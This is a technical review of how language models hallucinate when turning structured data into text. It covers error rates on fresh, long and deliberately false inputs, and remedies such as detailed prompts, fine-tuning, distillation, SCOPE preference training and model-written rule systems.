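The GEM ratings are some evidence that the systems don't rely on memorised text. SaarLST and DipInfo-UniTo did slightly better on new Wikidata triples than on WebNLG, and no model can have memorised a description of an invented entity such as Wonyer Lator. SaarLST's rating for omissions was 5.95 on invented data and 5.99 on true data. However, its underlying model dates from early 2024 or before, and Priyanka and colleagues didn't run the same check on their four prompted models.

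## Tests on new, long and deliberately false data

One reason to test models on new data is that they may have memorised the standard datasets. Another is that the texts in those datasets are short. In *Scaling Up Data-to-Text Generation to Longer Sequences*, Osuji, Mille and colleagues (2025) report an average of about 23 tokens for WebNLG and 17 for ToTTo. Kasner and Dušek (2024) also point out in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* that scores on these datasets are now so high that it is hard to tell strong systems apart.

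### Fresh data from five public sources

Kasner and Dušek wrote Quintd, a program that downloads structured data from public web services. Between November 2023 and January 2024 they used it to collect QUINTD-1, which has 100 test inputs from each of five domains: weather forecasts, phone specifications, ice hockey results, health statistics over time, and Wikidata entries. The inputs have no reference texts, so a model had no answers to memorise.

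The researchers gave each input to four aligned models: GPT-3.5 and three open models with 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr). The prompts included an instruction but no worked examples. A hundred crowdworkers and GPT-4 then separately marked the errors in the 2,000 texts.

| Model | Texts with an error, people | Texts with an error, GPT-4 | Errors per text, people | Errors per text, GPT-4 |
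|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 86% | 94% | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Mistral | 81% | 93% | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Zephyr | 76% | 89% | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 76% | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Some of the errors were glaring. In one hockey game, HC Norilsk won 5–1 away to Kristall Saratov. GPT-3.5 got the score right, but Llama 2 wrote that Saratov won "with a final score of 1-5" and led throughout. Mistral gave two results in the same text, a 1–0 win for Saratov and a 3–1 win for Norilsk.

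The type of error depended on the input. Crowdworkers marked an average of 4.7 contradictions and 1.9 uncheckable statements in each text that the open models wrote from weather data, which runs to thousands of tokens. In texts written from Wikidata entries, which are short lists of properties, they marked an average of only 0.1 contradictions but 1.0 uncheckable statements. The models seem to have lost track of values in long inputs and added unsupported details to short ones. For example, Mistral described the company Driven Brands in one sentence about its industry and country, while Llama 2 added a founding year and a headquarters that GPT-4 marked as absent from the data.

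The models made all these errors even when the prompt asked for accuracy. When the input didn't include units, the models guessed them, which is risky for a wind speed that could be in metres per second or kilometres per hour. When the researchers added a sample input to the prompt, the models put names from the sample into their descriptions of other data.

Zephyr allows a rough comparison of two kinds of alignment. It is a version of Mistral 7B trained with DPO, while the Mistral model in the test had only instruction tuning. Crowdworkers marked a third fewer errors in Zephyr's texts than in Mistral's, but Zephyr's texts were 15% shorter. GPT-4 marked only 13% fewer, which the shorter texts could explain. The two models also learned from different instructions, so this is very weak evidence that preference training helped.

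Individual error marks are not very reliable. People marked 22% of all words as errors and GPT-4 marked 21%, but they gave the same label to the same word in only 6% of cases. In later work with the same kind of data, Kasner and colleagues judged only about half of such marks correct, whether they came from crowdworkers or models. Averages are more reliable, as the error counts from GPT-4 and from people had a correlation of 0.93 across models and domains. The 76–86% range is therefore a rough estimate, but there is little doubt that weather reports were much harder than Wikidata entries and that GPT-3.5 did better than the open models.

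### Newer models on the same inputs

Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent repeated the test with newer models in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026). They later trained some of these models for the task, but the results below come from prompting alone. GPT-5.1 marked the errors. The table gives errors per text, with the three 7B models from 2024 averaged together.

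| Domain | 7B models of 2024, marked by people | The same, marked by GPT-4 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 7.7 | 9.1 | 3.37 | 2.53 | 0.76 |
| Health statistics | 2.6 | 3.1 | 1.20 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Ice hockey | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Phones | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.17 | 0.49 | 1.05 |
| Wikidata | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.12 |

The two studies used different judges, so small differences between their results are meaningless. On phones, GPT-4 marked 70% more errors than people did in the same texts, so the gap between 1.9 and GPT-4.1's 1.05 might come entirely from the change of judge. But that change can't plausibly explain the fall from eight or nine errors per weather report to fewer than one. Song and colleagues also had three people annotate 240 texts, and GPT-5.1 ranked the systems much as they did (a correlation above 0.90). The annotators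 agreed well with each other about incorrect facts, but much less about which statements the data couldn't support.

The units also differ, as GPT-4.1's results are average errors per text and GPT-3.5's are the share of texts with an error. A text can contain several errors, but every faulty text has at least one, so GPT-4.1's average of 0.12 on Wikidata descriptions means that at most 12% of them were faulty. Over all five domains it averaged 0.57 errors, so at most 57% of its texts had one. The true share is probably well below that, because errors tend to cluster in the same texts. For GPT-3.5, the share was 61% when people marked the errors and 76% when GPT-4 did.

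Qwen3-8B averaged 1.3 errors per text, while the 2024 models in the table averaged 3.2 or 3.9. All of these models are aligned and about the same size, so neither greater size nor the mere presence of alignment can explain the improvement. Better pre-training or better alignment could explain it, but the comparison can't separate the two.

GPT-4.1 made surprisingly many errors on phones, twice as many as Qwen3-32B. This may be because a model trained on many phone reviews adds what reviews usually contain. GPT-3.5 did this in 2024, when it described a phone's "sleek and compact design" although the phone's record gave only its measurements and weight.

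By the time of the second study, the QUINTD-1 inputs had been public for more than two years. Many of the facts were already old when the inputs were collected, since the phones included one released in 2014. A language model could have learned those facts from other pages, but not an official reference text for any input, because none exists. Anyone who wants newer inputs can run the program again, and *FreshTab* (2025) takes a similar approach to tables.

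### Restaurant descriptions checked by trained annotators

*RAGTruth* has more dependable error labels. Its annotators had degrees in English, communications or related fields. Two of them checked each text independently, and a third review settled large disagreements. The collection includes 1,033 records of restaurants and nightlife venues from Yelp. Each record lists attributes such as parking, Wi-Fi and outdoor seating, and includes up to three customer reviews. Six aligned models from 2023 wrote an objective overview of each business.

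| Model | Texts with a hallucination | Marked passages per text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 28% | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 70B (compressed to 4 bits) | 84% | 1.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86% | 1.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 93% | 2.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | 95% | 2.71 |

The range is very wide for models that had all been through instruction alignment. Size doesn't explain it, because Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters did hardly better than the 7-billion version, and the version in between did worst. On question answering and news summaries, though, the larger Llama 2 models made fewer errors per hundred words. Whatever OpenAI did differently in pre-training or alignment mattered far more than whether a model was aligned.

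The models also hallucinated much more often when describing the records than in the other tasks in the collection. Across all six models, 69% of the business descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 29% of answers to questions and about 30% of news summaries. The researchers attribute this to the models' inconsistent handling of the structured format, particularly opening times and attributes.

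Across the collection, unsupported additions were considerably more common than contradictions. A large share of the errors of each type were obvious, such as an invented detail or a wrong number, rather than subtle shifts in meaning. Two annotation rules increase the number of additions counted. First, a true statement, such as that a restaurant takes credit cards, counts as a hallucination if the input doesn't contain it. Second, an empty field means only that nobody filled it in, so if the Wi-Fi field was empty and the text said that the bar had no Wi-Fi, the annotators marked an unsupported addition. That inference could keep a customer away, although some readers would forgive it.

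This dataset also shows why human annotation was necessary at the time. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to find the faulty business descriptions in a test sample, it caught every one, but more than a third of the texts it flagged contained no hallucination.

### Up to 69 triples at once

The venue records average a few hundred tokens, and a person can check one in a few minutes. Osuji and colleagues collected 537 graphs about cities and people, each with 8 to 69 triples. A native speaker of English and Irish needed over an hour to write both versions for each graph, so the comparison with human writing covers only 21 graphs, with an average of 35 triples.

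Five language models wrote texts in English and three wrote texts in Irish. Both groups included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. FORGe, a rule-based system, also wrote texts in both languages. Two LLM judges, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated every text from 1 to 7 for omissions, additions, grammar and fluency.

As the graphs grew, ratings for the strongest models (GPT-4.1, Claude and Qwen3-32B) fell only moderately, and less than those for FORGe, the human writer and the smaller models. But these models were better at including all the data than at avoiding additions. Additions were the only criterion on which the human and rule-based texts matched or beat the strongest models. In Irish, GPT-4.1 scored lower on additions than every system except a fine-tuned Llama 2, whatever the size of the graph.

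The lengths of the texts are consistent with this. Given the same triples, the human writer produced 191 words of English on average and FORGe 185, while GPT-4.1 produced 279 and Claude 315. In Irish, GPT-4.1 wrote 320 words and the human 190. Some of the extra length is wordiness, but some may be facts that were not in the triples.

There is good reason to distrust the LLM judges here, since Claude was rating its own texts and both judges preferred the grammar and fluency of language models to those of a native speaker. But this bias makes the finding about additions more convincing, because on additions the judges marked down the kind of text they otherwise favoured.

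The researchers tested the LLM judges by cutting the last 10%, 30% or 50% of the sentences from the human-written texts, and the ratings for omissions fell further as more sentences were cut. They did not test the judges on planted additions, the errors that LLM judges have missed most often in other studies.

### Statements that require counting

All these tasks mostly ask a model to repeat what the data contains. A useful description of a table often has to say something that no single cell contains, for example that most of the patients over 70 are smokers. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, tested this kind of sentence. Its truth depends on two sets of rows, the rows that it is about ($R$) and the rows that have the property in question ($S$):

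$$\text{most}(R, S) \iff |R \cap S| > \tfrac{1}{2}|R|$$

If a table has six patients over 70 and three of them smoke, "most patients over 70 smoke" is false and "at least half of patients over 70 smoke" is true. "All" requires every row in $R$ to be in $S$, "some" requires at least one, and "no" requires none. To write a true sentence, the model has to pick out the right rows, count them and choose a word that fits the count.

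The researchers had GPT-5.5 make up 100 tables, each with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns, on subjects such as health care and farming. Four open models wrote 20 statements about each table. Each model then wrote a short Python program to check its own statements. For this step, the researchers gave it the column names and the statements but not the values, so it couldn't tailor the program to the answers. Running the program on the table gave a verdict of true or false. The researchers also checked by hand each model's statements for 30 tables.

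| Model | True statements, by program (all completed tables) | True statements, by people (30 tables) | Agreement between program and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.3% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.8% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

The human figures are the better estimate because the programs were too strict. Of the 211 verdicts that people disagreed with, 172 rejected a true statement. Some programs treated "most" as "all", and others rejected an "either-or" statement because one half of it was false. In at least eight cases, the program reported that no row broke the rule but still returned "false".

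Almost no statements mentioned anything that wasn't in the table. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which was wrong nearly half the time, referred only to columns, categories and values that existed. Its errors were miscounts and misused quantifiers, so a check that looks only for unfamiliar names and numbers would have missed them all. The early basketball networks made comparable mistakes with half-time scores.

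OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored higher than a Llama model more than three times its size. The gpt-oss models reason step by step before answering and the Llama models don't. This may explain the result, since a model can keep a tally of rows as it reasons, but Eida and colleagues don't claim that it does because the two families also differ in other ways. Some models used up their token limit on reasoning before they began to answer, and gpt-oss-20b completed only 78 of the 100 tables. Its score is too high if the missing tables were the hard ones.

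The 96.5% accuracy is for single sentences. If errors are independent, a list of 20 such sentences has only a 49% chance ($0.965^{20}$) of being entirely true. The tables were also very small and tidy. However, the four models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones are now available.

### Altered and invented facts in four languages

False data can show whether a model uses its input or its memory, but human raters in the GEM competition may have marked sentences down merely for being false. Kochelka and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2026, with nine open models and more than 100,000 texts.

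The researchers started from questions native speakers wrote about Czech and Slovak topics covered in local Wikipedia articles. A language model turned each question and its answer into one to nine triples, which gave 1,023 sets of real facts. For 912 of these sets, the researchers also made an altered (false) version and an invented one, following the GEM method. Each tested model described every set in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with about 25,000 speakers. The researchers instructed the models to use only the triples and keep all values exactly as given.

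The large group consisted of Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b. The medium group had four models, from Gemma 4 E4B to Gemma 4 31B and Llama 4 Scout. The small group had three models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. Kimi K3 judged faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Models | Real facts | Altered facts | Invented facts | Texts in English | Texts in Upper Sorbian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.97 | 4.85 |
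| Medium | 4.78 | 4.73 | 4.76 | 4.94 | 4.29 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.73 | 3.75 | 4.70 | 1.43 |

False data made almost no difference to scores, which fell by 0.02 points for the large models and 0.07 for the small ones. Both drops were smaller than the judge's bias between true and false inputs.

Language mattered far more. In Upper Sorbian, the small models scored 1.43, close to the bottom of the scale. Texts also lost points for being in the wrong language or copying the triples unchanged, so a low score isn't proof of invented facts. Kimi found one of these two faults in about 23% of all the small models' texts. Since a quarter of the texts were supposed to be in Upper Sorbian, these models most likely couldn't write it. The large models could, but their fluency dropped to 3.53, while their faithfulness stayed at 4.85. *Finding Errors in LLM Outputs*, a slide presentation on the Quintd research,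 also reports worse results outside English and better results from newer models.

The researchers looked for signs that disbelief causes errors by asking each model to classify every set of triples as real, altered or invented, then comparing its faithfulness on the sets it classified as real with that on the rest. Large models showed hardly any difference. Medium models scored slightly higher on data they classified as false (4.80) than on data they classified as real (4.72), the opposite of what disbelief would produce. Only small models did clearly worse on data they classified as false, scoring 3.44 compared with 3.88 on data they classified as real.

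However, these averages combine models that classified very differently. Gemma 4 E4B, the least faithful of the medium models, labelled 92% of its inputs as real, which lowered the medium models' average for inputs with that label. Among the small models, Tiny Aya applied about four-fifths of the "invented" labels. Kimi found unsupported statements in 12.8% of the small models' texts about inputs they labelled as invented, compared with 3.6% for inputs they labelled as real. Much of that gap may reflect the difference between Tiny Aya and the other two small models.

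A stronger instruction didn't help either. The researchers told the models to treat every triple as authoritative and not to correct, hedge or refuse. Nearly half of the new texts were identical to the old ones, and the average score worsened by 0.012 points.

The choice of local facts limits what the experiment can show. It reduces the risk that the models had seen the test, but they often had not reliably learned the facts that the false data contradicted. A model that has never learned when a village church burned down, for example, has no basis for favouring another date over the one in the triple. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, classified only 54% of the inputs correctly, when guessing would give 33%, and the small models were barely better than chance.

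The clearest failures came from better-known subjects. One altered triple dated the Battle of White Mountain, a famous Czech defeat, to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct date. When the data gave 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, the model rejected the date because Kryl had not been born yet. Both corrections violated the instructions, although many readers would welcome them and a newspaper might prefer a system that makes them. Readers also can't tell from the text that 1620 came from the model's memory and not from the data. This habit would do harm where the database is right and the popular version is wrong, for example after historians have revised a date that thousands of older web pages still repeat.

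## Experiments on removing the errors that remain

The strongest aligned models seldom contradict a short list of facts, but they still add details that aren't in the data, and they make more mistakes when the input is long. Researchers have tried to remove these errors by changing the prompt or training the model further. They have also had a language model write a program that generates the texts instead.

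### More detailed prompts

The easiest remedy is to give the model more precise instructions. Iarosh, Panchenko and Salnikov (2025), in *On Reducing Factual Hallucinations in Graph-to-Text Generation using Large Language Models*, began with the prompt "Translate from graph to text" and expanded it. In the final version, they instructed the model to use only information from the graph, included worked examples, and asked the model to go through the triples one at a time, checking its wording, before giving the description.

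One test graph contains only the date of birth and occupation of Nie Haisheng, a fighter pilot. With the short prompt, Llama 3 8B added that he was "a professional aviator". When told to use only the graph, it gave just the two facts.

The researchers compared the short and final prompts on the 2020 WebNLG test set, using AlignScore to measure faithfulness.

| Model | AlignScore, short prompt | AlignScore, detailed prompt | BLEU, short prompt | BLEU, detailed prompt |
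|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 26.9 | 24.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 31.5 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | 0.94 | 29.2 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.95 | 28.7 | 34.0 |

The detailed prompt helped every model except Llama. The two prompts differ in several ways, so the scores don't show whether the examples, the instruction or the checking caused the improvement.

It is also unclear which errors became rarer, because nobody counted them by hand. Iarosh and colleagues discuss wrong facts and skipped facts together. In one of their examples, an older fine-tuned system called P2 credits a film's script to its composer (a contradiction). In another, it leaves out one of a person's two places of residence (an omission). AlignScore tests whether one text (the context) supports everything in another (the claim), so it doesn't penalize skipped facts if the graph is the context,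 or added facts if the graph is the claim. Iarosh and colleagues don't say whether they used the graph as the context or the claim.

P2's own AlignScore of 0.15 is hard to believe because its sample texts are mostly correct, and Mahapatra and Garain measured 0.72 for a fine-tuned T5-large on WebNLG. Something probably went wrong in measuring the 0.15, so it is poor evidence that prompted models beat fine-tuned ones. The comparison between the two prompts is safer because it uses the same models and procedure.

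The detailed prompt makes the model write out its working for every triple, so each description takes more computation. Worked examples can also introduce errors. Kasner and Dušek saw models copy names from a sample input into descriptions of other data.

The choice of examples may matter too. *Team SaarLST at the GEM’24 D2T Task* (Jobanputra and Demberg, 2025) describes PropertyRetriever, a program that indexes the relations in a training set, then finds the examples that share the most relations with the new graph and have a similar number of triples. For Marek Dolan, it would look for graphs with the relations "club", "goals" and "home ground". The prompt would then show the model how people had expressed those relations for other players and clubs.

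The system, SaarLST, had the best average ratings in the GEM competition. In their subtitle, Jobanputra and Demberg credit the retrieval method with substantially reducing hallucination. They didn't run the same model with randomly chosen examples or with none, so the ratings can't show how much retrieval contributed. The method also needs a stock of good examples that cover the relations in the new data.

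### Fine-tuning on clean pairs

A developer can also train an aligned model on data paired with texts that closely follow the data. Song and colleagues converted the graphs in about 40,000 WebNLG pairs to the file formats of the QUINTD-1 data, then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the pairs. They tested the models on QUINTD-1's five domains, which had no texts to train on, and used GPT-5.1 to count the errors in each output.

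| Domain | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B, tuned | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 2.53 | 1.86 | 6.10 | 16.66 |
| Health statistics | 0.99 | 0.43 | 2.11 | 2.61 |
| Ice hockey | 0.63 | 0.02 | 1.38 | 1.49 |
| Phones | 0.49 | 0.65 | 1.22 | 2.16 |
| Wikidata | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

After tuning, the large model made fewer errors in four domains, while the small one made more errors in four. An 8-billion-parameter version made fewer errors in three domains and more in two.

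The small model's weather reports grew from an average of 126 tokens to 767. WebNLG's graphs have at most seven triples, and its texts express all of them. A small model that has learned to express everything in its input probably does the same with a forecast of several thousand tokens and loses track of where it is in the data.

For the large model, most of the improvement came from a drop in unsupported additions. Averaged over the five domains, these fell from 0.35 to 0.08 per text, while contradictions fell only from 0.50 to 0.41. Additions also fell on phones, from 0.42 to 0.23, but total errors rose there because contradictions increased from 0.03 to 0.20 and miscellaneous faults, such as repetition, from zero to 0.16. Scores from a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also got worse on phones and better in the other domains. But Gemma 3 27B improved in all five domains after the same tuning,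 so the phone result may be specific to Qwen.

The quality of the training texts mattered. Song and colleagues also tuned Qwen3-32B on KELM-Q1, a filtered collection whose texts a program had constructed. The tuned model made 5.06 errors per weather report and 1.86 per phone description, far more than without tuning. KELM-Q1 has fewer than half as many pairs as WebNLG, which may account for some of the difference.

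Tuning on the E2E restaurant descriptions reduced errors to 0.39 in the phone texts and to zero in the hockey reports, but the texts left out more information. The hockey reports scored 2.56 for covering the important content, on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.99 after tuning on WebNLG.

The WebNLG-tuned model may also be more accurate partly because it writes less, since the error counts ignore omissions. Its hockey reports averaged 40 tokens, down from 75. Its weather reports scored only 2.76 for coverage, where a score of 3 already means several key points are missing. Song and colleagues rated the untuned model's coverage only on phones, so their ratings can't show how much the tuning reduced coverage in the other domains.

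### Training a small model on a large one's texts

Tuning on WebNLG worked for the large model but not the small one, so Song and colleagues used the large model as a teacher. In this method, called distillation, the teacher writes descriptions of data from the new domain and the small model trains on them, so nobody has to write texts for that domain.

They had only 100 real inputs per domain to start from, so they made more:

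- They kept some parts of a record and dropped the rest. A hockey record has eight main parts, which gives $2^8 - 1 = 255$ combinations, or 25,500 inputs from 100 games.
- They changed values, for instance by swapping details between two phones or altering a number in a table, to stop the student from memorising its training data.

The teacher described each new input, and the student trained on the results with the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Making new inputs from 100 real ones generally worked better than collecting 500 real inputs. The researchers suggest that the cut-down inputs are easier for the teacher to describe, so the student learns from better texts.

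The experiments used both the untuned Qwen3-32B and the WebNLG-tuned version as teachers. The table gives errors per text, averaged over the five domains, for students trained on a mixture of cut-down and altered inputs.

| Model | Contradictions | Unsupported additions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B with no further training | 1.54 | 0.53 |
| Untuned 32B teacher | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Its 1.7B student | 0.66 | 0.32 |
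| WebNLG-tuned 32B teacher | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Its 1.7B student | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.14 | 0.47 |

(The paper's text gives 1.13 contradictions for the tuned teacher's student, but the counts for the separate domains are too low for that.)

Each student made about as many additions as its teacher but more contradictions, as expected from the likelihood argument. A small model can copy from its training texts the habit of mentioning or leaving out things outside the data, but it may not be able to get every value right in a long input. The results for GPT-4.1 are consistent with this explanation, since it made the fewest contradictions in the table but nearly as many additions as the untrained small model.

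Almost nine-tenths of the remaining contradictions by the tuned teacher's student were in weather reports. It averaged four contradictions per weather report, compared with 1.55 for a student trained only on cut-down forecasts.

Three of the researchers also marked errors by hand in texts about 12 inputs from each domain, using the best student for that domain. The students made fewer errors than the untrained and WebNLG-tuned small models in every domain. They also made fewer errors than their teachers on phones, hockey and health statistics, but this comparison is biased against the teachers because the researchers deliberately chose inputs on which the teacher had made errors, so that the sample would contain every type of error. On hockey, the teacher averaged 0.42 errors in this sample, compared with 0.02 in GPT-5.1's count over the full test set.

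Two LLM judges rated the students' coverage above that of both other small models and close to the teachers', so the students didn't achieve their low error counts by omitting more than those models. Their texts can still contain little detail. For a table of Thailand's Covid vaccinations, one student's caption gave only the rise in people vaccinated per hundred, from 0.0 in February 2021 to 79.51 in September 2022.

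Most of the computing happens in advance. The teacher can take up to 12 hours to write the training texts for one domain. The student then trains in about an hour on a single GPU and describes 100 inputs in under five minutes. The method is less general, however, because each new domain needs its own training texts and student.

### Preference training against deliberate hallucinations

Distillation gives the model only texts to imitate. Preference training can also teach it what to avoid, but this requires bad examples. *SCOPE* presents a way to produce them automatically.

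The method splits a dataset of inputs and reference texts in half and fine-tunes a model on the first half. For each input in the second half, it then writes a flawed text by switching at random between two models. One is the fine-tuned model, which sees the data $x$. The other is the original base model, which sees only the words written so far. Each token comes from

$$y_t \sim (1 - \alpha_t)\, p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) + \alpha_t\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

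where $\alpha_t$ is 1 with probability $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. After "Marek Dolan has", the tuned model would write "12". The base model, which has never seen the triples, might write "15" or "played", and the tuned model would then have to carry on from there. The result is fluent text with realistic errors. The final step is DPO, with the reference text as the preferred answer and the flawed text as the rejected one.

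The choice of $\alpha$ strongly affects the flawed text. One table gives 1874 as the year Daniel Henry Chamberlain, the 76th governor of South Carolina, took office. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the flawed text is mostly right but adds that he was the first governor elected by popular vote. With 0.4, it describes him as the first woman elected governor in the United States. With 0.8, it describes an object that a Japanese astronomer discovered.

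If the flawed texts are too similar to the good ones, DPO lowers the probability of both and the model begins to repeat itself. If the flawed texts are about something else entirely, the model can tell them from the good ones without using the data, so it learns little. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best.

The table compares SCOPE with ordinary fine-tuning on all the data, using Llama 2 7B. FeTaQA is a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. The entailment score is the lowest probability from Dušek and Kasner's two-way test, so an omission or a hallucination can lower it.

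| Dataset | Entailment | PARENT recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | 46.4 → 51.9 | 80.6 → 86.1 | not available |
| E2E | 92.6 → 94.6 | 86.4 → 87.2 | 41.8 → 38.7 |
| FeTaQA | 39.1 → 43.0 | 78.7 → 83.4 | 39.7 → 39.0 |
| WebNLG | 79.4 → 83.4 | 79.2 → 86.0 | 48.4 → 48.2 |

The researchers treat the first two measures as signs of faithfulness, but PARENT recall measures how much of the data a text covers. If a text states every fact in the data, adding an invented one does not lower its recall. The gains in recall therefore suggest fewer omissions.

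A human evaluation gives better evidence about added details. Five annotators compared 125 pairs of ToTTo descriptions and were told to count any detail that wasn't in the table as a fault, even if it was true. They found SCOPE's text more faithful in 40% of pairs and the ordinary model's in 15%. The rest were ties, which included pairs where both texts had faults, so the evaluation doesn't give an error rate.

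These results come from base models fine-tuned for a single task. The researchers also tried the method while training Llama 2 7B on Alpaca's general instructions, which is closer to how developers make an aligned model. In that setting, the entailment score on ToTTo rose only from 35.9 to 37.8.

SCOPE needs good reference texts because it always treats the reference as the better answer. On WikiBio, where most references include information that isn't in the table, it would reward adding such information. BLEU also fell by three points on E2E. The researchers attribute such drops to different wording rather than worse prose, but they didn't ask people to rate fluency.

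Some older methods leave the trained model unchanged and adjust its token choices as it writes. In critic-driven decoding (Lango and Dušek, 2023), a separate classifier estimates at each step whether the data supports the next token, and this estimate is used to adjust the token's probability. In tests reported in *SCOPE*, the method raised Llama 2 7B's entailment score on WebNLG only from 79.4 to 79.5, and GPT-4 rated 86% of its texts equal in faithfulness to those from ordinary decoding.

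The researchers tuned the classifier's weight to get the best entailment score. The best weights were between 0.01 and 0.10, so low that the classifier could hardly change anything. They point out that the method was designed for smaller encoder-decoder models, where it may have more to correct.

### Programs that a language model writes

*Leveraging Large Language Models* describes a different division of labour, in which the language model does its work before any text is needed.

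The system in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025) makes one pass through the training examples. Whenever its existing rules don't cover an example, a language model writes Python code that produces the reference text from the triples.

To describe a new graph, the system finds the rule that covers the most triples, runs it, removes those triples and repeats. If no rule fits what remains, it prints the subject, relation and object of each remaining triple in a row. No language model runs at this stage, so generating each text takes almost no compute.

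For Dolan, one rule might fill in "{player}, whose club is {club}, has {goals} goals." The rule would print 12 because it copies the value and stores nothing about other footballers. If no rule covered the home ground, the text would end with "Eastmere Town home ground Quarry Lane", which is complete and faithful but isn't a sentence.

A faulty rule makes the same error every time it is used. If the reference text used to write the rule began with "Young", the code might print "Young" for every player, even one aged 38. A person can find that word in the code and delete it, which nobody can do with a neural network's weights. The hand-written rules in the GEM competition had similar strengths and weaknesses. Having a language model write the rules saves labour, but someone still has to check them.

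### What each remedy gives up

The studies used different models, data and measures, so the table below can't rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Unsupported additions | Contradictions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt | Effect not measured separately | Effect not measured separately | More computing for every text |
| Retrieved examples | Effect not isolated | Effect not isolated | A stock of examples with matching relations |
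| Tuning Qwen3-32B on WebNLG | Down 77% | Down 18% | Possibly coverage, and accuracy on some long inputs |
| Distillation from the tuned teacher | Down 91% | Down 42% | Generality, and many hours of the teacher's time |
| SCOPE | Fewer, according to people | Probably fewer | A second round of training, and some similarity to the references |
| Model-written rules | Only those written into a rule | Only those caused by a faulty rule | Fluency, especially on new relations |

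None of these remedies affects only contradictions. Distillation from the untuned teacher comes closest, cutting the small model's contradictions by 57% and its additions by 40%. The step in Iarosh and colleagues' prompt that checks each triple also suits contradictions better than additions. It starts from the data, so it can reveal a wrong or missing value, but an invented detail has no triple to trigger a check. Only the prompt's separate instruction to validate every written fact covers additions, and it depends on the model recognising its own additions.

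A company that describes one kind of record thousands of times a day can use a distilled model or a set of rules and lose little that it needs. A general assistant can't specialise like this, and one tuned only on WebNLG might become worse at following instructions, as Vicuna did in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Further training can also raise toxicity. The experiments with WebNLG tuning, distillation and SCOPE didn't measure toxicity, so a developer who uses one of these methods on an aligned model would need to test for it.
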